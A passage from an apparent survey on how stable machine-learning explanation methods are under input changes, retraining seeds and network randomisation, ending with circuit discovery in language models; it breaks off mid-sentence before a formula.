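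The results for JPEG compression and speckle noise are harder to interpret. These changes cut the four classifiers' accuracy to between 72 and 83 per cent, which means many predictions must have changed, and the explanations should have changed with them. Accuracy stayed similar under lower contrast, but individual predictions may still have changed. A cleaner test would include only images for which the classifier's probabilities barely changed.

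In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024; later published in the conference volume *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) tested explanations for tabular data, keeping only altered cases with the same predicted class. They generated about 100 altered versions of each case by moving it slightly towards real cases from nearby groups, which avoids impossible combinations, such as an applicant with more years of employment than years of age. They then explained every version and averaged the rank correlations with the original explanation.

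The explanations combined DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network layer by layer. Vascotto and colleagues left out LIME, SHAP and the plain gradient because earlier work had found them unstable. They called an explanation non-robust if the average correlation was below 0.80. By this standard, 28 to 30 per cent of cases in data on census income, bank marketing and home-equity credit had non-robust explanations. These were ordinary cases that nobody had altered to cause trouble.

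The percentages depend heavily on how the three methods are combined. In the white wine data, 7.5 per cent of cases counted as robust when Vascotto and colleagues merged the rankings, and 56.5 per cent when they averaged the scores. In the mushroom data, no case counted as robust under either approach, although the network classified every training example correctly. However, the changes to the mushroom data were not so small, because each of the 21 features had a 15 per cent chance of taking its value from another mushroom, so about three were redrawn each time.

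Vascotto and colleagues attribute the mushroom result to the threshold and suggest setting a lower one for each dataset, based on the distribution of the robustness scores. This makes the test more lenient for an erratic method, as does a tolerance derived from reruns.

### Unstable models and unstable methods

An unstable explanation can correctly describe an unstable model. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original photograph and the altered one, and that the two maps differ because the network itself is fragile. The same is true of the max function. A method that returned the same gradient at both inputs would be wrong for at least one of them.

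Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the right standard depends on the purpose. An engineer looking for faults in a model needs to see everything that affects the output, including background noise. Someone who uses the model to learn about a disease or a market needs the stable patterns, so the two researchers want explanations for that person to be even more robust than the model. The second standard would be bad for a rejected loan applicant, because if the bank's model reacts to meaningless details in her record, an explanation that leaves them out hides a reason to complain.

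In other cases, a change in the explanation can only come from the method or its settings. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) constructed such a case in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, using two networks for handwritten digits. The first received pixel values from 0 to 1. The second received the same images with 1 subtracted from every value, and an adjustment in its first layer cancelled the shift exactly. The two networks therefore had the same outputs and gradients for every image. Their gradient maps were identical, but their maps of the gradient multiplied by the input were not.

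In the loan model, for example, suppose the bank stores years in the job relative to the average of five, so that three years becomes −2, and adds 10 points to the formula to keep every score the same. The gradient is still 2, but multiplying it by the input now gives −4 instead of +6, even though the applicant and her score haven't changed.

Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros also failed the test, because zero represents black in the first format and white in the second. It passed with a black image as the baseline in both formats, but failed again when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant shift. The fault seems to lie more in the rule for choosing the baseline than in the method, because Integrated Gradients always gives the same result if the user applies the same shift to the baseline as to the data. Users can't make this correction when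 they multiply the gradient by the input, because that method has no baseline.

A few checks can separate the two kinds of instability. The easiest is to rerun the method on the original input with different seeds, as in a sweep of settings. If those explanations differ from each other as much as the explanations for the original and changed inputs do, the cause is sampling.

If the explanations agree across seeds, the user can test them against the model. The gradient at (1.00, 0.99) implies that raising x₂ by 0.005 has no effect, while the gradient at (0.99, 1.00) implies that it raises the output by 0.005. Running the model confirms both, so the gradient changes because the model's behavior does. For other methods, the user can recompute the scores as exactly as possible, using more steps or all feature combinations. If the scores still jump, the method is computing its intended quantity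 correctly. The user may still prefer a different quantity, since Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both exact for the max function but only one of them jumps.

Testing the method on a linear model with the same features also helps, because a linear model's gradient is the same for every input. Any large change in a gradient explanation must then come from the method or the software.

Vascotto and colleagues trained three networks of different sizes on each dataset and counted how often the networks disagreed on the predicted class. In the home-equity credit data, they disagreed on 44 per cent of the cases with non-robust explanations and 18 per cent of those with robust ones. The figures for census income were 19 and 6 per cent. This suggests that many unstable explanations come from regions where the data only weakly constrains the model, and where a bank should perhaps distrust the prediction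 too. But in the dry beans and cancer data, the networks disagreed practically as often in both groups, so agreement between networks doesn't rule out an unstable explanation. The cases with unstable explanations may also simply lie near the border between two classes, where models tend to disagree anyway.

### What smoothing buys and costs

Smoothing reduces instability without changing the model. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves an upper limit on how fast SmoothGrad's scores can change. The limit grows with the model's largest gradient, shrinks as the noise increases, and doesn't depend on the number of features. For the max function, raising the noise from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the ratio from 5.6 to 2.8.

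However, SmoothGrad no longer describes the model at that point. With unlimited samples, it gives the exact gradient of a different function, the model's average output over the noisy copies. At (1.00, 0.99) that average is 1.05, whereas the model returns 1.00. SmoothGrad's score of 0.47 for x₂ implies that a small increase in x₂ would raise the output, but the output doesn't change until x₂ passes 1.00. SmoothGrad can be more accurate than the gradient for larger changes. Raising x₂ by 0.2 increases the output by 0.19, while SmoothGrad predicts an increase of 0.09 and the gradient predicts none. Users of SmoothGrad therefore have to state how large a change the explanation covers.

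SmoothGrad can also replace sensitivity to the input with sensitivity to the random seed. With 50 noisy copies, each score in the max example has a standard error of 0.07, which is larger than the 0.056 difference between the exact scores for the two inputs.

Something similar may have happened in the medical study. For ResNet-50 on the skin images, SmoothGrad's average SSIM was 0.62 under lower contrast, 0.61 under JPEG compression, 0.61 under speckle noise and 0.62 under tiny changes designed to disturb the heatmaps. Such different changes should not all have the same effect, so most of the difference between the maps probably came from the random noise SmoothGrad adds. Repetto and colleagues could check this by running SmoothGrad twice on the unchanged images. Smoothing still helped against the designed changes, for which the plain gradient's SSIM was only 0.29.

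Dombrowski and colleagues avoid sampling by calculating the explanation on a copy of the network in which softplus units replace the ReLUs. The original network still makes the predictions. Rounding off the kink in the max function with β = 12 gives (0.53, 0.47), about the same as SmoothGrad. The method needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each. In their experiments, the method recovered the original heatmaps from manipulated images and made new manipulation much harder, though not impossible. They prove the equivalence with SmoothGrad only for a network with one layer, but the maps also looked similar for deeper networks.

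### Training a steadier model

Robust training changes the model itself. The developer penalises sharp changes during training or trains on deliberately altered inputs, so that the model has gentler slopes and less curvature. The plain gradient is then steadier and still correctly describes the model that makes the decisions. If a bank used the rounded version of the max function as its model, the model's true gradient at (1.00, 0.99) would be (0.53, 0.47).

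But its output there would be 1.05 instead of 1.00. A steadier model makes different predictions, and they can be worse, as they were for the adversarially trained classifiers in the study of settings. Some kinks also belong in the model. If a bank's lending policy gives no credit for income above $50,000, a model that smooths out the cap will score people near it incorrectly. Robust training also doesn't help an outside auditor, who has to explain the model the bank already has.

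### What a certificate guarantees

Certified stability replaces a test on a sample of nearby inputs with a guarantee for all of them. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, provide one for each pixel of a heatmap. Their procedure marks the top K per cent of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant, and repeats this for many noisy copies of the image. If a pixel gets the same mark in more than a share τ of the copies, it receives a certificate for that mark. Otherwise the procedure abstains. The certificate covers every change to the image with a total length below

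R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

where σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

The same rule works for the top feature of the max function. With σ = 0.1 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.067. At (1.00, 0.80), x₁ comes first in 92 per cent of the noisy copies and gets a certificate, which guarantees that it will still come first in most copies after any change shorter than 0.067. This is correct, because the kink is 0.14 away. At (1.00, 0.99), x₁ comes first in only 53 per cent of the copies, so the procedure abstains. Abstaining is more useful than giving a confident ranking that a rounding error might reverse.

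For photographs the guaranteed distance is tiny. With fairly strong noise (σ = 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1) and τ = 0.75, R is 0.17. Spread over the 150,000 values of a photograph, this is about a ninth of one brightness step per value. The random changes of 8 steps in the experiment by Ghorbani and colleagues were about 70 times as long. The certificate covers the worst possible change of a given length, and random noise usually does much less harm, so a heatmap may well survive changes far beyond R. A larger σ increases R, but it also makes the images so noisy that the classifier performs worse.

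The certificates apply to the smoothed, two-level map, not to the original scores. Like EMR-1, they don't rule out uninformative maps. A program that always highlights the same disc would get a certificate for every pixel. If K is 5, so would even a program that ranks the pixels at random, because each pixel falls outside the top 5 per cent in about 95 per cent of the copies and counts as reliably unimportant. Anani and colleagues therefore measure localisation and faithfulness separately. Of the 12 methods they tested on five ImageNet classifiers, LRP and RISE had the best balance. RISE covers random parts of the image and records the effect on the score.

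Some certificates define "stability" differently. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) call an explanation stable if revealing a few more features, beyond those it selects, doesn't change the model's prediction. In one example, the parts of a photograph that LIME selected were enough for the classifier to recognise a loggerhead turtle, but revealing three more parts changed the label to "coral reef". An explanation could fail this test even if it were identical on every run.

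Jin and colleagues point out that earlier guarantees of this kind held only for a smoothed classifier, which was less accurate than the original. They instead estimate the share of harmless additions by random sampling, which works on the original model. The same calculation can test whether an explanation stays within a tolerance when the input changes slightly. If the explanations for 59 randomly altered versions of an input are all within that tolerance, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that at most 5 per cent of such alterations would produce an explanation outside it. As with any random sample, this does not cover the worst case.

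## Changes to the model, and explanations that do not follow them

A random seed sets a neural network's starting weights, the order of its training examples, and often which units are temporarily switched off during training (a technique called dropout). If a bank retrains its loan model on the same data with another seed, it gets a different network, usually with about the same accuracy. The rejected applicant might then get the same decision but a different main reason for it. Either the explanation method is unstable or the two networks decide in different ways, and the explanations alone don't show which.

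### Two hundred versions of one text classifier

Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, measured how much the seed matters. They trained CamemBERT, a French language model with 110 million parameters, to tell opinion pieces from news reports on a Belgian broadcaster's website. They did this 200 times with the same 8,000 articles, changing only the seed. Accuracy on 1,000 test articles ranged from 93.1 to 96.6 per cent. They then kept the 100 models with the closest accuracies, between 95.0 and 95.7 per cent, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

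They then used LRP, which gives each word a score, to explain the models' predictions for two short news texts. The correlation between different models' explanations was 0.13 for one text and 0.38 for the other, where 1 would mean identical explanations and 0 unrelated ones. For all 200 models, the correlations were 0.15 and 0.39, so selecting equally accurate models didn't make the explanations more alike.

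If a word's score is the sum of a part that all models share and a part that varies with the seed, the correlation between two models is

r = S / (S + N)

where S is the variance of the average scores across words and N is the variance across models for the same word. By this reading, the models share only 13 per cent of the variation in scores for one text and 38 per cent for the other.

For one news article, the models with seeds 1 and 2 relied mostly on punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while the model with seed 3 relied on nouns such as "government" and "European Union". Someone who saw the explanation for only one model would conclude that the classifier recognises news by its style or by its subject, depending on the model. Bogaert and colleagues also trained a much simpler model on 19 linguistic features, such as negations and adjectives. Its training always ends at the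 same solution, so its explanations never change, but it was only 88.9 per cent accurate.

A follow-up by Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, compares models in which the seed affects all the weights with models in which it affects only the final layers. For a 51-word text, it keeps the seven highest-scoring words of each explanation. Across 100 seeds, these included only 10 different words for the models with mostly frozen weights, but most of the words in the text for the fully trained models. LRP is deterministic, so this variation must come from training.

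The follow-up measures stability by correlating each explanation with the average explanation. This gives higher figures than comparing models in pairs, because a pairwise correlation of r corresponds to a correlation of about √r with the average. The same explanations that have a pairwise correlation of 0.13 therefore score 0.36 on this measure.

The average can be quite stable. With r = 0.13, two averages over 50 models each would correlate at about 0.88. But the average may not describe any model that someone uses. If some models recognise news by style and others by subject, the average will show a mixture of both. The follow-up leaves open whether the explanations form such clusters.

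Rerunning the explanation program would not reveal this variation. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) tested both sources of randomness on data from four online courses, using five seeds for the model and five for the explanation program. The importance scores varied widely with the model's seed but much less with the program's seed, which had almost no effect in two of the courses.

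### Retrained image and tabular models

An early test on medical images found low agreement for most methods. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) trained the image classifier InceptionV3 twice on chest X-rays and used eight explanation methods to compare the two networks' heatmaps for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and pneumonia. XRAI, which scores whole regions of an image, had the highest structural similarity (SSIM), at 0.64 for pneumothorax and 0.84 for pneumonia. SmoothGrad had the lowest, at 0.18 and 0.27.

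They also compared InceptionV3 with DenseNet-121, which has a different architecture. For pneumonia, every method's maps were less alike between the two architectures than between the two copies of InceptionV3. For pneumothorax, SmoothGrad's maps were more alike between the architectures than between the copies, which is hard to explain and suggests that such low scores are mostly noise. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), which studied the same question, found that maps were most alike across architectures with Grad-CAM and least alike with SmoothGrad. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, so they have less detail that could differ.

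As a standard of comparison, Arun and colleagues used pairs of networks trained to mark the diseased area directly. Their outputs had an SSIM of 0.98 for pneumothorax and 0.80 for pneumonia. This standard seems too strict for classifiers. Networks that learn from doctors' markings all have the same target, whereas a classifier only has to detect whether the disease is present. Arun and colleagues mention that a chest tube implies a pneumothorax. If one classifier relies on the tube and another on the edge of the lung, their heatmaps should differ.

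In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated the sources of randomness in training. They trained groups of 100 networks on three tabular and two image datasets. In each group they varied only the starting weights, only the order of the data, only the dropout, or all three. They kept the networks whose accuracy was close to the best in the group, and compared explanations only where two networks predicted the same class.

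On the tabular data, varying the starting weights generally gave the lowest overlap between the most important features, about as low as varying everything. Changing the data order or the dropout had less effect. The pattern was similar across the gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and LRP, which suggests that much of the variation came from the networks rather than from one unstable method.

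The sources of chance differed less on images. Apicella and colleagues suggest that accidental agreement is more likely with images, because the top 10 per cent of a small colour photograph contains about 307 values. But two unrelated maps overlap by 10 per cent on average whatever the number of features, so the number of values can't explain a higher average overlap. The image networks also had a different architecture from the tabular ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data.

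Explanations can also agree in outline but differ in detail. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examines networks that plan delivery routes, with four training seeds for each design. Explanations of two networks of the same design matched on the most important stop only about half the time. They matched on the most important type of feature in 63 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the design. Some of this higher agreement may be due to chance, since there are fewer feature types than stops.

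*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) looks for accidental cues that image models rely on. The correlations between models' attributions over whole image regions stayed stable across training seeds, so such summaries can be reliable even if the attributions for individual pixels are not.

### When are two models similar?

Whether such differences count against a method depends on D, the distance between models in global EMR-1. A difference in accuracy is a poor choice for D. Two classifiers that each get 50 of 1,000 articles wrong are equally accurate, but if they have no mistakes in common, they disagree on 100 articles. In the experiments by Apicella and colleagues, some groups of almost equally accurate networks had at least one disagreement on about half of the test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

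A significance test doesn't settle which models are equivalent. Bogaert and colleagues point out that smaller differences in accuracy become significant with more test articles, so models that count as equivalent on one test set might not on a larger one.

Comparing explanations only for cases with the same prediction is better but still not enough. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that tree-based and linear models can classify people identically and still have different attributions. A rejected applicant would then have to change different things to get a loan, depending on which model the bank used. Because the models really do differ, an explanation method that gave them the same attributions would be misleading.

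Comparing outputs, as Schuster and Boge suggest, doesn't work for the gradient either, because two models can have nearly the same output for every possible input and very different gradients. Suppose the bank's retrained model is

f′ = f + 0.1·sin(100·years)

The two models' scores never differ by more than 0.1 points, but the gradient for years in the job is always 2 in the original model and varies between −8 and +12 in the retrained one. This difference would worsen the gradient's Global EMR-1 score, although the gradient is correct for both models.

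Exact SHAP behaves differently. Each of its scores is an average of differences between outputs, so if no output changes by more than 0.1, no score can change by more than 0.2. In general,

|aᵢ − a′ᵢ| ≤ 2·max|f − f′|

where the maximum covers all the inputs SHAP constructs when it fills in missing features, and both calculations fill them in the same way. This makes differences between SHAP explanations informative. If years in the job gets +6 from one model and −4 from the other, the models' scores must differ by at least 5 points for some of the constructed applicants. These may be unrealistic applicants who never appear in the test data, which is how the models can seem equivalent until someone explains them.

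A tester could instead define D by the networks' weights, but this is too strict, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights without changing what the network computes. Nielsen and colleagues list "implementation invariance" as a requirement, meaning that two networks that give the same output for every input should get the same attributions.

LRP can fail this requirement. Suppose two networks add x₁ and x₂. The first has hidden units with the values x₁ and x₂, and the second has x₁ + 1 and x₂ − 1. For inputs of 1 or more, their outputs and gradients are the same. In its basic form, LRP passes each hidden unit's value back to its only input, so at (3, 3) it gives (3, 3) for the first network and (4, 2) for the second. The CamemBERT study used a version of LRP adapted to transformers, so this example doesn't show that the same thing happened there. But some of the variation between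 seeds could have come from LRP, and repeating the study with a method that depends only on the network's outputs would help to test this.

Implementation invariance isn't always desirable either. Bogaert and colleagues mention the objection that different procedures can reach the same answer. The explanations should differ if an engineer wants to know which procedure a network uses, but they should be the same if an applicant wants to know how her score would change. D therefore has to compare what the explanation is meant to describe, which for many uses means comparing outputs on altered inputs as well as real ones.

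One way to avoid choosing D is to check whether explanations differ less when models have more in common. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a procedure that trains several networks, each without one part of the data. For every example in the omitted part, it compares the explanation from the network trained without it with those from the other networks. It groups the distances by whether both networks are right about the example or only one is. A method that follows the model should usually give smaller distances when both are right. But two networks can both be right for different reasons, so even a perfect method would not separate the two groups completely.

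Instability across retrained models is thus weak evidence against a method, but it limits what users can conclude. A bank can tell an applicant why its current model refused her, but it can't present that reason as a fact about credit risk if the same method would give a different reason for an equally good model. Bogaert and colleagues imagine a court whose software gives many different explanations for one judgment, with no basis for choosing between them. Apicella and colleagues recommend reporting how often each feature is among the most important across several models, and treating cases with strong disagreement as uncertain.

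### Randomising the network

Models that should get different explanations are easier to find. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its explanations should differ from those of a trained network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

For the parameter randomisation test, they used a trained network to make a heatmap for an image. They then replaced the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and made another heatmap for the same image. They continued down the network one block at a time until every weight was random, and compared each new map with the original. In another version, they randomised a single layer and left the rest of the network unchanged. The networks included InceptionV3, trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks trained on images of handwritten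 digits or clothing.

The data randomisation test compared the heatmaps that two networks produced for test images. One network was trained on the correct labels. The other was trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and it could only guess the labels of new images.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM, called Guided Grad-CAM, failed because their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. Guided Backpropagation also still marked most of the digit as positive evidence when the network had been trained on shuffled labels.

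Adebayo and colleagues found mixed results for Integrated Gradients and for the gradient multiplied by the input. In the maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after several of the model's blocks had been randomized. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high for the absolute values of the scores, but fell to about zero almost immediately for the signed scores.

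Multiplying by the input can produce this pattern. Suppose 80 per cent of an image's pixels are black, with the value 0, and the rest are equally bright. The black pixels all score zero whatever the network does. If two networks have unrelated gradients, the rank correlation between their maps will average 0.98 when signs are ignored and 0 when they are included. The high figure arises only because both maps are of the same image. Software often displays the absolute size of the scores, which removes their signs, the part of the map that depends most on the network.

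Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no trained model, but its pictures closely resemble some heatmaps. They explain the resemblance using a network with a single convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which units around it are active. In an even area of the image, the same pattern of activity repeats, so all the pixels get the same value. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge shows up in the heatmap even if the weights are random, and someone who expects to see a bird will find its outline convincing.

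Two of the methods Adebayo and colleagues tested clearly failed, and at least two others passed. Schuster and Boge therefore overstate these results when they take them as a sign that most heatmap methods violate global EMR-2.

### Disputes about the test

Random networks are an imperfect control because a convolutional network with random weights still responds to edges, so a map that marks edges may describe it correctly. If a trained network relies on the same edges, the maps for the two networks should look alike. Adebayo and colleagues accept that such maps may reveal something about the architecture, but not about what the network learned.

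*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the test's outcome depends on the images. It proposes a version with several objects in each picture, such as a digit and a shape. One network learns to name the digit and another the shape, so a good map should highlight a different object for each. Both networks' maps should also differ from those of a random network. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation both passed this version, so the paper concludes that the test gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

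This seems to be an improvement, because the tester knows roughly which part of the picture should matter. It also compares two networks trained for different tasks, which is closer to what users need. A method might react to the difference between a trained and a random network but miss the difference between two trained ones. But the tasks are artificial, and a method that can tell a digit from a shape may still fail on a photograph with one object.

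The threshold for passing also matters. Arun and colleagues ran the parameter randomisation test on their X-ray classifiers. A method passed if its map from the fully random network resembled the original map less than its maps of two randomly chosen X-rays resembled each other. This threshold takes account of how similar a method's maps usually are. But chest X-rays look much alike, so it may be lenient for methods that follow the outlines in an image. That could be why Guided Backpropagation passed on both of their datasets after clearly failing in 2018, although they did not test this explanation.

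Passing the randomisation test shows only that the map changed, not that the trained network's map is better. SmoothGrad passed on the pneumonia images, yet its maps located the disease better when the network was random than when it was trained. A program that drew a random heatmap using the network's weights as a seed would also pass. Noise makes the test easier to pass, so a tester should compare the change after randomisation with the change between two runs on the same network.

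Researchers still use the tests despite these problems. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to models that locate objects in images, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses layer-by-layer randomisation to check the heatmaps of a new type of image classifier. The test takes little computation and is useful for rejecting methods whose explanations do not depend on the model, but it is much less suitable for ranking the methods that pass.

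### One photograph, two classes

An explanation can also fail to change when the user asks the same model about a different class. Rudin's 2019 article, which argues against black-box models for important decisions, shows two nearly identical heatmaps for the same photograph of a dog. One marks the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute. Schuster and Boge count this as a violation of EMR-2.

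In a classifier with only two classes, such as "lend" and "refuse", the probabilities add up to 1, so any change that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. Their gradients are therefore exact opposites. If the software shows only the size of each score, the explanations for the two classes will be identical for every applicant and every model.

ImageNet classifiers have 1,000 classes, so Rudin's example needs another explanation. The classifier may use the dog's face as evidence for both classes. Both maps would then be correct about where the evidence is, but neither would show what about the face suggests a husky or a flute. One pair of similar maps also doesn't violate the probabilistic version of EMR-2, which allows some exceptions. A user who wants to know why the classifier chose one class over another can generate an explanation of the difference between the two classes'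 scores. Nielsen and colleagues mention an extension of Grad-CAM that does this.

### Stability and responsiveness together

The pneumonia results of Arun and colleagues include an example of each combination. A method is "stable" here if its heatmaps for two separately trained networks have an SSIM above 0.5, and "responsive" if it passed their randomisation test.

| | Responsive to the model | Unresponsive to the model |
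|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
| **Unstable** | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |

A user who checked only stability would rate XRAI best. It was also the only method whose maps located the disease better than a fixed map that averaged the marked areas of all the training and validation images. But its maps stayed too similar when the network was randomized. XRAI sums scores over regions drawn from the image, which may explain both its stability and its weak response to changes in the network.

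The gradient's place in the table is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because the two trained networks may have relied on different signs of pneumonia. If they did, the gradient's maps should have differed between them. That doesn't account for the results of Integrated Gradients, whose maps differed between the two trained networks but didn't change enough when the network was randomized.

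On the pneumothorax images, Grad-CAM becomes unstable and the gradient becomes unresponsive, while XRAI and Integrated Gradients keep their places in the table. The 0.5 limit is arbitrary. Arun and colleagues chose it as the midpoint between no similarity and identity, but a blank background can raise the SSIM of two unrelated maps above it. To place a method in this table, a tester should therefore use the intended model and data, and set the stability limit by comparing explanations of unrelated images.

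## Circuits and learned features inside language models

The explanations discussed so far score a model's inputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead explain a network in terms of its internal parts. A circuit is a small part of a network that supposedly carries out one behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. A feature, in this field, is a pattern of internal activity that supposedly stands for one concept. The procedures that find circuits and features also depend on samples, seeds and settings. Most of the experiments below keep the language model fixed, so differences between their runs can't come from retraining it.

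### Finding a circuit step by step

Most language models are transformers, which consist mainly of attention heads and MLP blocks. Attention heads copy information from one word to another, and MLP blocks process the information at each word. Every component adds its output to a shared stream, which connects it to the later components that read the stream. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a study of circuits in the early language model GPT-2 small, counts 32,491 connections between its 144 heads, 12 MLP blocks, input and output. A typical search for the few connections that matter has seven steps, each of which involves a choice.

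1. The researcher writes pairs of prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, use "The book on the table" as a clean prompt, which calls for a singular verb, and "The books on the table" as the corrupted one. The wording, the number of pairs and the kind of corruption are all settings.
2. The model runs on both prompts, and the software stores what every connection carries. The researcher chooses a number to sum up the output, such as the probability of singular verbs minus that of plural verbs.
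3. The model runs on the clean prompt again, but one connection now carries its value from the corrupted run. This is called patching. Some researchers insert an average value or zero instead.
4. The change in the output is the connection's score. The researcher can calculate it exactly or approximate it.
5. The software combines the scores from all the pairs, using the mean or the median.
6. It keeps the connections with the largest scores and drops any that lead nowhere. The researcher sets the cut-off.
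7. To test the circuit, the software patches every connection outside it and checks whether the model still behaves as before. The researcher chooses the measure of faithfulness.

For a connection e, a clean prompt x and a corrupted prompt x′, the score in step 4 is

S(e) = Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) − Y(x, Mₑ(x))

where Mₑ is the value that the connection carries and Y is the output. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, put the cost of exact scoring at two model runs per connection and prompt pair. For GPT-2 small and 1,000 pairs, that is about 65 million runs.

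Researchers therefore often use edge attribution patching (EAP), which multiplies the gradient at a connection by the difference between its clean and corrupted values. EAP scores all the connections at once, but because it relies on the gradient, it can miss values whose effect has levelled off, like the loan applicant's income. A variant called EAP-IG reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several steps between the two inputs, as Integrated Gradients does.

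Backup routes cause a different problem. Suppose the output is max(a, b), and two connections each carry a 1 in the clean run and a 0 in the corrupted run. Patching either one alone changes nothing, so both get a score of 0 and neither enters the circuit. ACDC, an algorithm that removes connections one by one, would drop whichever it tested first and then keep the other. The two possible circuits have no connection in common, but both reproduce the output perfectly. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term strong non-uniqueness for cases where two circuits each stay within a small tolerance of the model's accuracy but have little overlap.

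### A hundred resampled datasets

Méloux and colleagues studied three tasks and three models. The tasks were subject-verb agreement, Indirect Object Identification (IOI), and Greater-Than. In IOI, the model has to work out which person in a short story is the indirect object, and in Greater-Than it has to supply a later year than the one in the prompt. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B, and a version of Llama-3.2-1B that its developer had further trained to follow instructions.

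They first measured how much a connection's score varied from prompt to prompt in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of the exact scores was often about half their mean, so a connection's importance can differ greatly between prompts. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. When the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10 per cent of the mean, so connections whose scores differ by only a few per cent can easily swap places at the cut-off.

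Next they created 100 datasets by drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement, and ran EAP-IG on each. The table shows the average overlap between the resulting circuits, measured with the Jaccard index (the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either). The percentages are circuit errors, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differed from the full model's. The paper's tables have no entry for GPT-2 small on Greater-Than.

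| Model | Greater-Than | IOI | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | – | 0.67 (11%) | 1.00 (8%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 (21%) | 0.39 (66%) | 0.66 (80%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 (21%) | 0.34 (69%) | 0.69 (75%) |

The only circuit with perfect overlap consists of a single connection, which makes the result less impressive. The Llama circuits for subject-verb agreement are fairly stable, but their stability is of little use because their answers differ from the model's on at least three-quarters of prompts.

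Méloux and colleagues also generated new datasets, and they paraphrased the prompts for every task except subject-verb agreement. On the other two tasks, the average overlap was 0.43 with resampled prompts, 0.75 with new datasets and 0.80 with paraphrases. They infer that the general mechanism is more robust to rewording than its individual connections are to sampling noise. But it is odd that new prompts changed the circuits less than resampling the old ones did. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the error was 66 per cent with resampled prompts and only 15 per cent with new datasets. The experiments may therefore differ in some other way, such as the number of prompts.

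Changing the settings had an even larger effect. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues compared seven combinations of settings with a "median circuit" chosen to represent all seven. On Greater-Than, one combination produced a circuit whose overlap with the median circuit was 0.086. That combination differed from the median circuit's settings in how it combined scores across prompts and in what it inserted when patching. On IOI, a version of EAP that uses the gradient only at the clean and corrupted inputs produced a circuit with an overlap of 0.071.

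These circuits are tiny. The first pair have 10 and 28 connections and share 3 of the 35 found in either circuit. The second pair have 9 and 6 and share 1 of 14. At a similar level of overlap, two circuits of 100 connections would have only 16 in common (16/184 is 0.087). This overlap is still far above chance. Even in GPT-2 small, random circuits of 10 and 28 connections would share about 0.009 connections on average.

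The two Greater-Than circuits were about equally faithful, with errors of 20 and 19 per cent. The two IOI circuits were equally poor, at 69 per cent, so their disagreement is weak evidence about how the model does the task. The faithfulness measure also looks weak. All five Greater-Than circuits that used values from the corrupted prompt had an error of 20 per cent, although they ranged from 10 to 23 connections and some had little in common. On IOI, two identical circuits of six connections had errors of 69 and 82 per cent, presumably because the settings also determined how the test replaced everything outside the circuit. An empty circuit would be a useful control.

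Some connections recur across circuits. In 330 circuits for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, found with many combinations of settings, only 464 of the 32,491 connections appeared at all. The most common one, from an MLP block to the output, was in 92 per cent of the circuits.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap and the variation in circuit error over at least 100 resampled datasets. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap is at least 0.8. In the table above, only the circuit with one connection reaches that threshold. It is strict for small circuits, because replacing one connection in six already lowers the overlap to 0.71. They also want researchers to justify their settings, test others, and vary the strength of the corruption. In GPT-2 small, the overlap was most erratic when they corrupted prompts with noise of amplitude 0.2,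 so a circuit found at that level needs particular caution. *Certified Circuits* (2026) goes further and offers a guarantee that a circuit will not change under limited changes to the dataset.

Better scoring can remove some of the noise. EAP-IG gives every step between the corrupted and the clean input the same weight, even if a connection's value hardly changes during that step. Wu and colleagues weight each gradient by the change in the value instead:

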